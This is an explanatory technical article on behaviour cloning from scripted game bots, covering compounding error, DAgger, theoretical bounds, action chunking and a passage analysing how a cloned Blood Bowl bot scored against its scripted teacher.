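# Behaviour cloning from a scripted teacher: why the copy falls short, and what reinforcement learning, self-play and scripted actions change

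## What is behaviour cloning, and what would it mean to reach the teacher's level?

Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method that trains a program to copy a teacher's recorded decisions. The teacher, human or artificial, performs a task many times, and a neural network learns to predict the teacher's response to each situation. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from another agent's behaviour, and engineers have applied it to driving, robotics and games since the late 1980s. In games, the teacher is often a *scripted teacher*, a bot that follows hand-written rules. The resulting network, the *clone*, usually plays worse than the bot.

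### The vocabulary, with a dice game

In the dice game Pig, two players race to 100 points. On each turn, a player rolls one die as often as they like. A roll of 2 to 6 adds to the turn total, while a 1 wipes out the turn total and passes the die to the opponent. A player can also hold, which adds the turn total to their score and ends the turn.

A *state* is the situation in which a player must decide. *Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game* (Zhu and Ma, 2022) represents a state of Pig as three numbers: the player's own score, the opponent's score and the turn total. An *action* is one of the available choices, which in Pig are to roll or to hold. A *policy* is a rule, learned or written, that gives an action (or probabilities over actions) for each state. For example, "hold at 20" is a written policy of rolling until the turn total reaches 20 or is enough to win, and then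 holding.

The *reward* is a number that the game returns after each action. In Pig it is 1 for reaching a win and 0 for everything else. The *horizon*, written $H$, is the number of decisions a player makes in one game. In simulations of the one-die game, Zhu and Ma counted about 19 turns per game for both players together. At roughly four decisions a turn, $H$ comes to about 40. The *expected return* of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it collects in an average game:

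$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]$$

In Pig, the expected return is the probability of winning against a given opponent. *Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) reports that Hold at 20 wins 47.8% of games against an optimal player when it moves first and 41.3% when it moves second, so its expected return against that player, averaged over the two seats, is about 0.45. Hold at 20 is a decent script with known faults, which makes it a convenient stand-in for the larger scripts in this field.

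### The cloning objective

Suppose a computer has recorded $N$ decisions by the teacher, each a state $s_n$ and the action $a_n$ that the teacher took there. Behaviour cloning looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average negative log-probability of those actions:

$$\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_n\mid s_n)$$

A decision adds 0.01 to the sum if the network gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, the loss can fall to zero, but only if the network gives the teacher's action a probability of 1 in every recorded state.

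Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation over whole games. The probability of a recorded game is the product of the probabilities of the dice rolls and the policy's probabilities for the actions. The dice probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the policy that best predicts the actions is also the one that makes the recorded games most likely.

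The formula has no reward term. Cloning learns a direct mapping from states to actions "without explicitly modeling the reward function", in the words of the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). So when two copies of a script play each other to produce the data, the loser's moves count as much as the winner's.

Suppose a player in Pig has 78 points and a turn total of 20, and the opponent has 99 points. The teacher's rule, hold at 20, banks the points and takes the player to 98. The opponent then wins with any roll but a 1, so the player's chance of winning is one in seven. Rolling again would have won immediately with probability five in six. Yet a network that learned to roll here would incur a large training loss, which would push it back towards holding. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises this kind of objective more generally, because treating the teacher's action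 as the exact target also pulls the learner towards actions that are not the best ones.

Sources differ on whether cloning presupposes a good teacher. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says the method assumes that the expert acts optimally. Foster and colleagues let the expert be any policy, and their guarantees concern only how close the clone comes to it. The second view is more useful for scripted teachers, because almost nobody believes that the script plays optimally. A clone can still copy a suboptimal teacher successfully, though it may not play well.

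The formula also averages over states that the *teacher* visited. If the clone makes a mistake, it may reach states that are missing from the data and make another mistake there. This problem is called compounding error.

### What is special about a scripted teacher

Researchers can get more data from a script simply by running it again. The largest example comes from NetHack, a single-player dungeon game in which one playthrough can take tens of thousands of keypresses. For *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAscend, the scripted bot that won a 2021 NetHack competition, for 109,545 games and stored about 3.5 billion decisions. For *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) extended the bot's code, the recording format and the game environment to log which of the bot's internal routines chose each action, and generated another 109,907 games.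 Researchers can't generate more human games on demand in this way, and the human games in *Dungeons and Data* do not even include the keys that the players pressed.

Researchers can also run a script on states it would never have reached by itself. Foster and colleagues describe the general scheme, *online* imitation learning, in which the learner plays and the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A script can keep labelling for far longer than a human expert, who would quickly tire.

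A script's memory complicates both advantages. AutoAscend tracks properties of the creatures and objects it has met, and a controller switches it among eleven strategies, such as fighting or exploring. Its next move can therefore depend on facts that are no longer on the screen. To label a learner's states, such a script has to follow the game from the first move. A network that receives only the current screen may be unable to reproduce the script, however long it trains. Theorists usually exclude this case by assuming *realizability*, which means that some setting of the network's parameters matches the teacher exactly. The assumption is reasonable for hold at 20, whose choice depends on the three numbers of the state, but doubtful for AutoAscend.

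The record also doesn't show how the script ranks its options. It contains "hold", but not whether rolling was nearly as good or a blunder. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes imitation from knowledge distillation on this basis, since in distillation the student network learns from another network's full set of probabilities.

The script may also be mediocre. AutoAscend's median score was almost three times that of the best neural entrant in its competition, but its scores are orders of magnitude lower than those in games that humans have won. The scripted bot that *MimicBot* (Pezzotti, 2021) cloned for the board game Blood Bowl plays about as well as a human novice.

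A network that copies an existing program can have practical advantages over it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that algorithmic experts are often slow and use a lot of memory, while a trained network answers in a fixed time. Copying is also useful in games because other training methods can then keep improving the network, which they cannot do with hand-written rules.

### Below the teacher, level with it, above it

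Discussions of cloned bots tend to merge three claims:

- the clone scores below its teacher;
- the clone wins some games against its teacher, but not most of them;
- the clone cannot exceed its teacher.

Pezzotti's paper contains versions of the last two. It reports that the clone won many games against the script without beating it consistently, and states that behavioural cloning "cannot exceed the performance of the agent it is imitating". The result only weakly supports that statement, because a perfect copy would not consistently beat its teacher either.

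The reason is symmetry. Let the *score* of a player be its wins plus half its draws, divided by the games played. If the clone is an exact copy, a match between clone and teacher is the script playing itself. Say the side that moves first scores $x$ on average. The side that moves second then scores $1-x$, and a copy that takes each seat equally often averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)=0.5$$

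The copy and its teacher need to take turns moving first, because the first move can be an advantage. In simulations on Rosetta Code's *Pig the dice game/Player*, a hold-at-19 policy won 54% of games against itself when it started, so a perfect copy that always moved first would look slightly better than its teacher. If 40% of games end in draws, a perfect copy wins only 30% of them, and a reader who looks only at the win rate will wrongly conclude that the copying failed.

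So even a flawless clone shouldn't be expected to win most of its games against the teacher. But a score well under 0.5 means that the clone failed to learn some of the teacher's skill, and that needs an explanation.

The claim that a clone *cannot* exceed its teacher is stronger than either observation. Pezzotti argues for it on the grounds that the clone only approximates the script's actions and does nothing to improve on them. That is true of the objective, but it does not show that every departure from the script makes the clone win less often. A clone of hold at 20 that mistakenly rolled in the position above, 78 points against 99, would win more often. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write more cautiously that the imitator is "not in general intended to outperform the expert", and they list methods that do outperform the expert by adding other mechanisms.

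### Two yardsticks

Researchers can compare a clone with its teacher by having each perform the same task separately and comparing their average returns, or by having them play each other.

Average return is the only choice for a single-player game. Foster and colleagues define the clone's *regret* as $J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{clone})$, and for NetHack the return is the points that the game awards. The average can mislead when a few games earn enormous totals. In the dataset of Hambro and colleagues, games played by the bot AutoAscend have a mean of 10,105 points and a median of 5,422, while human games have a mean of 127,218 and a median of 836. The humans' mean is more than twelve times the bot's, even though the bot's median is more than six times theirs.

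The teacher's own average score differs between datasets. In the second dataset, from Piterbarg and colleagues, the same bot averaged 8,166 points, nearly a fifth less than in the first. They attribute the difference to a setting that ends a game after too many keypresses that don't advance it. A clone that averaged 8,166 would match its teacher's score in one dataset but fall well short of it in the other, so a fair comparison runs the clone and the teacher under the same settings.

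A head-to-head match against the teacher avoids these problems. The clone's score is its average return when a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The teacher's average return against itself is 0.5, so the clone's regret is 0.5 minus its score.

But a single opponent is a narrow test. Zhu and Ma note that against an opponent whose policy is known, some special strategy may do better than the optimal one. A bot can therefore score highly against the script by exploiting its habits, and gain little against anyone else. A perfect copy must score 0.5 against the script, but a different policy can too, because two different policies can be evenly matched. In the Rosetta Code simulations, a policy that holds after six rolls and one that holds at 19 points each won 53 or 54% of games when moving first against the other.

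Every such figure has sampling error. A win rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent games has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p=0.5$ and the 300 games that Pezzotti used, the standard error is 0.029, so a 95% interval extends about 5.7 percentage points either side. Draws reduce the error of the *score*. With 40% draws and evenly matched players, it is 0.022, and the interval extends about 4.4 points either side. A score of 0.47 over 300 games is therefore not enough to distinguish a clone from a perfect copy, but a score of 0.40 is. Distinguishing 0.48 from 0.50 in a game without draws would take about 2,400 games. If two bots each play 300 games against a third, the interval for the difference between their win rates extends about eight points either side.

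These formulas assume independent games and equivalent seats, and real matches may violate both assumptions. When Pezzotti ran the Blood Bowl script against itself, one side won 69 games, drew 119 and lost 112. Its score of 0.43 is more than three standard errors below the 0.5 expected from equivalent seats. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only once in several hundred 300-game matches.

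### Learning from the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a reward. The learner observes a state, acts, receives a reward and continues to the end of the game. The algorithm then makes actions that led to better returns more probable. In the Pig position at 78 points against 99, a learner that occasionally tried another roll would find that it usually won, and would start to roll more often there, whatever the script does. Pig doesn't require trial and error, because its rules are known and it has few enough states for a computer to calculate the best action in each. In larger games, the learner has to discover good actions by playing. If it begins with random moves, it may play for a very long time before it receives any reward, so a clone is a better starting point.

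Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponents are current or earlier copies of the learner. A learner that trains only against one script can earn its reward with any trick that beats that script. In self-play, the opponents change as the learner does. If a trick wins now, later opponents will play it too and may have learned to counter it. The 0.5 benchmark takes another form here, because a learner's expected score against its current copy is 0.5 however strong it becomes. Its self-play results therefore cannot show whether it is improving. Researchers need an outside opponent to measure that, and the scripted teacher is usually the one available.

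## How do small copying errors grow over a game, and can they be contained?

Compounding error appeared in one of the earliest applications of behaviour cloning, a small neural network called ALVINN that steered a modified Chevy van along a road. Pomerleau (*ALVINN*, 1988) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images and was considering a version that would learn from real images while a person drove. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

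Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau did train the network on a human driver's steering. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recording contains almost no examples of steering back to it. When the network drives, it sometimes drifts to one side and receives an image unlike any in its training data. Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be elsewhere on the road, and calculated the steering that would return the van to the driver's course. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

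The method relies on the geometry of roads, so it doesn't carry over to board games, where a programmer cannot change a position slightly and calculate the teacher's new move from the old one. But games have the same problem, because the teacher's data don't include the situations that follow a mistake.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the loss from copying errors can grow with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short informal derivation.

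Suppose the teacher earns one point per decision. The clone picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision, and after its first wrong action it is completely lost and earns nothing more. The probability that the first error comes at decision $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the clone then loses the remaining $H-t+1$ points. Its expected loss is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)=H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{H}\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

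When $\varepsilon H$ is small, this is close to $\varepsilon H^2/2$. The chance of an error somewhere in the game is about $\varepsilon H$, and an error at a random moment costs half the game on average. If each error cost only the point for that decision, the expected loss would be just $\varepsilon H$. For a game of 200 decisions, the difference is large:

| Error rate per decision | Points lost if errors are independent | Points lost if the clone never recovers | Approximation $\varepsilon H^2/2$ |
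|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 114 | 200 |

The approximation fails in the last row because the errors are no longer rare. Under these assumptions, a clone that predicts 99% of its teacher's moves correctly still loses more than half of the game. To lose only one point on average, it could make only about one error in 20,000 decisions.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem gives a bound of $\varepsilon H^2$, without the factor of 1/2, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the teacher's whole game and the errors can be concentrated at the start. If they all fall on the first decision, the copy makes an error there with probability $\varepsilon H$ and loses all $H$ points, so its expected loss is $\varepsilon H^2$.

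Both versions measure the loss in points per decision. In a game that only counts wins, the clone can lose at most one win. If any wrong move loses the game and the clone otherwise plays its teacher evenly, its score over $H$ decisions at error rate $\varepsilon$ is $0.5\,(1-\varepsilon)^{H}$. For 200 decisions, that is 0.41 at an error rate of 0.001 and 0.07 at 0.01. For small error rates, the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$, not $H^2$. Few wrong moves in a real game are that damaging, and some do no harm, so the error rate alone does not determine how well a clone plays.

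### DAgger: the teacher's answers in the student's situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing data by letting the student play. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has four steps:

1. Record the teacher's games and train a student on them by behaviour cloning.
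2. Let the student play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Run the teacher on each of those states, and record the action it would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train a new student on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the programmer keeps the student that does best in validation. The student's play determines which states enter the data, but the teacher always labels them. Optionally, the teacher also makes some of the moves in the early rounds, because a poor early student can fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

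How much this helps depends on whether the teacher could rescue a game after one of the student's mistakes. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return if the player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher makes every later decision. The *recoverability* constant $u$ is an upper limit on what a single wrong action can cost under this arrangement:

$$Q(s,\pi^*(s))-Q(s,a)\le u$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the teacher, and the inequality must hold for every action in every state the student reaches. In Pig, for example, a player with enough points to win may mistakenly roll again. The player can still hold and win on the same turn after five of the six possible rolls, so the mistake lowers the chance of winning by at most one sixth. In a game where one careless move gives the opponent a forced win, $u$ can be as large as the difference between a win and a loss.

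Let $\varepsilon$ now be the student's error rate in the states that the *student* visits. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})\le u\,H\,\varepsilon$$

The proof compares games in which the student plays the first few decisions and the teacher plays the rest. Each time the handover moves one decision later, the expected return falls by at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that decision. A whole game has $H$ such changes. With 200 decisions, an error rate of 0.01 and $u=5$, the student loses at most 10 points, while the clone that never recovers loses 114. If $u$ is as large as $H$, the bound is again $\varepsilon H^2$ and the advantage disappears.

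DAgger's bound depends on the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over all the rounds, plus a small constant. If no setting of the student network's parameters reproduces the teacher's action in all those states, further rounds cannot bring this error rate to zero, and the guarantee is weaker.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the student learned to steer using a linear function of the pixels. A student trained by behaviour cloning kept falling off the track, and more laps of human driving did not help because the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the student never fell off.

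In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The student was four linear classifiers, one for each button. The teacher always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its data never showed Mario standing right against one. The clone often got stuck there, and its results stopped improving as the teacher's data grew. DAgger's students got stuck too, but the next round's data then included what the teacher would do to get out. The best version of DAgger travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The remaining gap is probably due in part to the student, since a linear classifier with image features can only roughly approximate a planner that simulates the future.

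A scripted teacher makes step 3 easy because it can run alongside the student for any number of games. Twenty rounds of 1,000 games with 200 decisions each would produce four million labels, with little more computation than the games need. But the labels may be less reliable than the script's ordinary moves. The script's author wrote and tested the rules for situations that the script gets into, and a weak student will reach other situations. A script with memory may also base its labels on a plan that the student stopped following long ago.

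DAgger trains the student only to match the teacher, because it keeps behaviour cloning's objective and changes only the states in the data. Each time a student reached the Pig position at 78 points against 99, the hold-at-20 script would label it "hold", so more rounds would only reinforce the blunder.

### Is the quadratic growth inevitable?

Ross and Bagnell's bound limits how far a clone with a given error rate can fall short of the teacher, but it doesn't predict how low that error rate will be for a given amount of data. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a clone trained on a single game by the teacher performs as well as the teacher.

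They therefore asked how the loss depends on the number of recorded games, $N$. For a game with $|S|$ states and a teacher that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that the clone's expected loss is at most a constant times

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case, even one that plays $N$ games itself and queries the teacher in every state it reaches. Whatever games the student plays, it may leave some states unvisited. It can only guess what to do in those states, and in the worst case a wrong guess ruins the rest of the game. So DAgger has no general advantage over cloning. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Ross and colleagues, which improves on cloning only in games where the teacher can recover from a mistake.

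If the student knows the rules of the game and can calculate which states follow from which actions, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm reduces the growth from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$ or less. It copies the teacher in the recorded states. In the others, it picks actions so that it visits each state about as often as the teacher does. The formulas show how the loss scales, but they can't predict the loss in a large game, where $|S|$ is enormous and almost every position is new.

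Foster, Block and Misra reached a more favourable result by letting the student generalise between states. The core of the argument is short in a simplified case. Suppose the teacher is deterministic and the student must choose one of $M$ deterministic policies, one of which is the teacher's own (this is realizability). Consider a candidate that would disagree with the teacher at least once in a fraction $p$ of the teacher's games. The probability that $N$ recorded games contain no such disagreement is $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. The probability that *any* candidate this bad fits all the data is therefore at most $Me^{-pN}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits the data perfectly satisfies

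$$p\le\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{N}$$

Cloning will choose a policy that fits the recorded games perfectly, because the teacher's own policy is a candidate and does so. The formula that limits how often the student departs from its teacher does not include the game's length. For example, suppose a student learning the dice game Pig chooses among 100 rules, from "hold at 1" to "hold at 100". After 1,000 recorded games, we can say with 95% confidence that it would depart from its teacher in at most 0.8% of games.

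The clone and the teacher play identically until they first disagree, so if the total reward in a game lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's expected loss is at most $R\,p$. With one point per decision, $R=H$ and the loss grows only linearly with the horizon. In a game that counts only wins, $R=1$ and the loss need not grow with the horizon.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds $\varepsilon$ fixed as the game gets longer. Longer games also give the student more to learn from. $N$ games supply $NH$ examples, so the error rate per decision can fall in proportion to $1/(NH)$, which cancels one factor of $H$. This requires the student to use the same parameters throughout the game. If it had to learn a separate rule for the first decision, the second and so on, each rule would have only $N$ examples, and the quadratic growth would return. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues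 is based on that case. A neural network that plays the whole game with one set of weights avoids this problem.

Foster and colleagues extend the result to neural networks and to teachers that choose partly at random. With such random teachers, the loss can fall more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. They also tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, varying the horizon and the number of recorded games. For a given number of games, the clone's regret did not rise significantly with the horizon, whereas under the quadratic bound it could have quadrupled each time the horizon doubled. But the teachers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, so realizability was much more plausible than it is for a script with its own memory.

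Whether DAgger beats cloning also depends on whether we count games or labels. The comparisons above count whole games. *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) counts individual labels, and shows that a version of DAgger that collects one label per round needs fewer of them than cloning does. This is valuable when a human expert has to supply every label, but matters little with a script, because generating more labels takes almost no effort.

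### Continuous actions are harder

A clone of a board-game bot can choose exactly the bot's move, but a clone of a driver will always steer at a slightly different angle from the driver. An argument that counts games without disagreement doesn't apply to the driving clone, because it disagrees with its teacher at every decision.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, a clone's error in play can exceed its error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. This can happen even when the teacher is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from recordings, provided that the clone is also smooth and deterministic.

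The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own teacher. The student has too little data to tell which system is real. Each teacher keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A student that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not be imitating either teacher. A student that imitates closely destabilises one of the two systems, where its small errors grow exponentially. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, every learned policy eventually did worse than random inputs or no input.

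They also found that the lower bound for stable systems does not cover policies that react abruptly to small changes, add randomness in a way that depends on the state, or use more than the current state. Ordinary cloning also works if the teacher's data are spread out enough around its usual path. But if the system is unstable, on some tasks no method that learns only from the teacher's recorded behaviour can avoid exponential error growth.

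*Action chunking*, which is already standard in robotics, is a policy that uses more than the current state. The network predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the network receives another observation. Its success is usually explained by a shorter effective horizon. A robot that runs its network once every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so its errors have fewer chances to compound. Recent studies disagree about whether this is why it works.

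Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, attribute the benefit of chunking to stability. While a chunk of actions is running, the network does not react to the consequences of its own errors, and a stable system damps them. They prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. For other systems, they recommend adding random noise to the teacher's actions while it demonstrates the task. The noise pushes the teacher slightly off course, so the recording includes its corrections, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did. In one simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly query the teacher.

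Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, agree that chunking reduces compounding error but reject the shorter horizon as the cause. They compared it with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it does not shorten the horizon. They prove the same upper bound on compounding error for both methods. Their explanation is that the older observation comes from a point at which the robot had drifted less from the teacher's path. The table gives success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and on Tool Hang, a harder task from another benchmark:

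| Task | New action every step, current observation | Action chunks | New action every step, fixed delay | New action every step, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay beat chunking. On Tool Hang, it recovered only half of chunking's improvement, while a delay chosen at random at each step recovered nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking network also works like an ensemble, because it learns to predict the same action from several different observations. Neither kind of delayed policy reduces the number of decisions, so these results are strong evidence against the usual explanation that chunking helps by reducing that number.

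In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit of executing actions in chunks mainly to the teacher's memory. Their experiment is especially relevant to game bots because its teachers were scripts. One script assembled a piece of furniture by choosing each action from the current and previous observations, which the student also saw. The other had memory hidden from the student. It waited a secret number of steps before moving on, or repeated an alignment movement a secret number of times. Students of the first script did best when they reconsidered after every action, while students of the second did best with chunks of intermediate length. Without chunks, the robot would often line up with the table leg repeatedly and never pick it up, because two images don't show how many attempts it has made.

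Compounding error had a clear effect only when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even students trained on the script without memory did best when they carried out four actions at a time. From 200 demonstrations upwards, the best number of actions changed little with more data. Zeng and colleagues also tried a version of DAgger in which a person marked where each failed attempt went wrong and the script demonstrated a correction from there. Three rounds reduced simple failures such as missed insertions, but the endless realignments remained. The corrections came from a script with the same hidden memory, so they were as ambiguous as the original data. Giving students a longer history of observations worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations, students that received 12 to 20 past images and frequently reconsidered their actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the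 best student with two images.

These findings partly conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking still helped on Tool Hang when the teacher had no memory and the student had full information. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small, or that discarding the teacher's failed attempts, about 30% of the total, made the remaining data look as if they came from a teacher with memory. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across the Libero tasks between how much the human demonstrators' actions depended on the past and how much chunking helped, which counts against memory as the main cause. But Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task, fewer than the number at which compounding error still mattered in the furniture experiment, so the amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues tested compounding error on only one task, so their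 ranking of the two causes is tentative.

Chunking is a poor fit for most turn-based games, because the dice and the opponent's replies can make a planned sequence of moves useless. The results on memory apply to these games more easily.

### What follows for discrete games

Cloning should work well in a discrete game if the script is deterministic, the network receives all the information the script uses and can represent its rules, and training finds the right parameters. The share of games in which the clone ever departs from the script should then be roughly inversely proportional to the number of recorded games, however long the games are. Ten times the data should remove about nine tenths of the gap between clone and script. Random choices by the script would slow the improvement but not stop it.

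If a clone stays well below its teacher even as the data grow many times over, compounding error is not a sufficient explanation. Compounding multiplies the clone's errors, but something else must be keeping them from disappearing. The Mario experiment is a likely example. More data from the teacher did not help, probably because the student's linear classifiers could not match the planner even in the planner's own states. A student that did match it there would never have ended up against an obstacle, so it would not have needed to know how to get away from one. DAgger still improved the student's play by shifting its limited accuracy to the states where it was needed.

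A programmer can narrow down the cause by measuring the clone's error rate on new games played by the script. If the error rate levels off above zero even though the script is deterministic, the network lacks information or capacity, or its training has stalled. The programmer can test for missing memory by giving the network a longer history of observations, and for lack of capacity by using a larger network. If the error rate is still falling, the clone may only need more games. The NetHack datasets contain billions of decisions by a single script, which is enough to tell a plateau from slow progress.

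## How well did a cloned Blood Bowl bot play against its teacher?

Blood Bowl is a two-player board game that resembles a violent form of American football. *Blood Bowl*, a paper by Justesen, Moore and colleagues, proposed the game as a challenge for AI. Their software version, Fantasy Football AI, includes the scripted bot that Pezzotti used as MimicBot's teacher.

### The rules

Each coach normally has 11 pieces on a pitch of 26 by 15 squares, and scores a touchdown by getting the ball into the opponent's end zone. Each coach takes eight turns in each of the game's two halves, and can activate every piece in a turn. A piece can move or *block* an opponent next to it. For a block, the coach rolls one to three dice, depending on the strength of the two pieces and how many team-mates support them. The roll may push the opponent back or knock either piece down. A piece that falls may suffer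 an injury and leave the pitch. Pieces also risk falling when they move away from an opponent.

A coach's turn usually ends at once if one of their own pieces falls or loses the ball. This is called a *turnover*, and any pieces that have not yet acted must wait for the next turn. Coaches have a few re-rolls to avoid turnovers, but they also need to make safe moves before risky ones. A clone could therefore choose the same actions as its teacher and still play worse by taking them in a riskier order.

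Pezzotti puts the number of ways to play a single turn at about $10^{50}$, compared with about 30 in chess and 300 in Go. Learning by trial and error from random play is almost hopeless, because in 350,000 games between random players, neither side scored a touchdown. An earlier bot trained by reinforcement learning, starting with easier versions of the game, won only 70% of its games against a random player and none against the scripted bot.

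### The data and the network

Pezzotti ran the script against itself for 200 games and recorded 400,000 state-action pairs. Each side made about 1,000 decisions per game, or around 60 per turn, because activating one piece takes several. Pezzotti trained the network on 300,000 of the pairs and kept the other 100,000 for validation.

The network's input consists of 43 maps of the pitch, which show such things as where the pieces stand and which can still act, and 116 numbers for the general state of the game, including the score and the remaining re-rolls. Its output covers 17 types of action that each need one of 476 target squares, and 25 actions that need no target, such as using a re-roll, for a total of $17\times476+25=8{,}117$ actions. Most are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero. This and a few hand-written restrictions leave a few dozen actions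 to choose from.

Most of the network is *convolutional*, meaning it applies the same small filters at every square, so what it learns about a block in one corner of the pitch can help it in another. Earlier networks for the game mixed all the squares together before choosing an action. Pezzotti's network keeps the map of the pitch through to the output and uses the general information to strengthen or weaken whole maps.

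Training ran for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and took about 48 hours on one consumer graphics card. The network predicted the validation data best after 12 epochs. Pezzotti did not tune the training settings at this stage.

### The match

The clone won 61, drew 99 and lost 140 of its 300 games against the script. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.37. The 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.41, far below the 0.5 expected of a perfect copy in a fair match.

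The clone was weaker in both attack and defence. When the script played itself, each side scored an average of 0.64 touchdowns per game. Against the script, the clone scored 0.48 and conceded 0.89.

The clone and the script each won all 300 games against a random player, so their win rates can't show which is better. But the script scored more touchdowns, averaging 3.95 per game to the clone's 3.27. If touchdowns vary between games about as much as independent chance events do, this difference is more than four standard errors.

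The clone also did worse than its teacher against stronger opponents. Pezzotti later built four better bots from the clone, using reinforcement learning, self-play and scripted actions. Against each of them, the clone scored roughly 0.15 to 0.25 lower than its teacher did.

### An uneven match between identical bots

These other comparisons are valuable because the script's match against itself was lopsided, with 69 wins, 119 draws and 112 losses for one side, which makes the benchmark of 0.5 less secure. Pezzotti attributes the variation in such matches to the randomness of the game, but luck would produce a gap this large between equal sides only about once in 700 matches. Six of the bots in the paper played themselves and had decisive games, and the chance that luck would make at least one of those six matches this uneven is still only about 1 in 120.

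An advantage built into the game should help the same side whichever bot is playing. But the side listed first did badly when the script played itself, while in the other five matches between identical bots it won 543 games and lost 484. So the script is the more likely cause, if it isn't luck. For example, the script might choose between equally good squares in a fixed order that suits one direction of play better than the other.

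Pezzotti does not report whether the bots swapped sides during a match. If the imbalance is real and they did not swap, a perfect copy would score about 0.43 from the worse side and 0.57 from the better one. The clone's shortfall would then be 0.06 or 0.20, instead of 0.13. The smaller figure is 1.9 standard errors, not quite enough to rule out a perfect copy. The touchdowns against the random player and the results against the stronger bots make it very unlikely that the clone is a perfect copy, but the size of the shortfall is still uncertain.

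The imbalance is a serious problem for interpreting smaller differences in the same results. The paper reports two different scores, 0.54 and 0.51, for the version of MimicBot trained by reinforcement learning in its match against the script. Both are closer to 0.5 than the script's score against itself.

### Overfitting or compounding error?

The result could mean that the clone learned the script's decisions poorly even in positions the script itself reaches, or that it copied them well there but went wrong in the positions that followed its mistakes.

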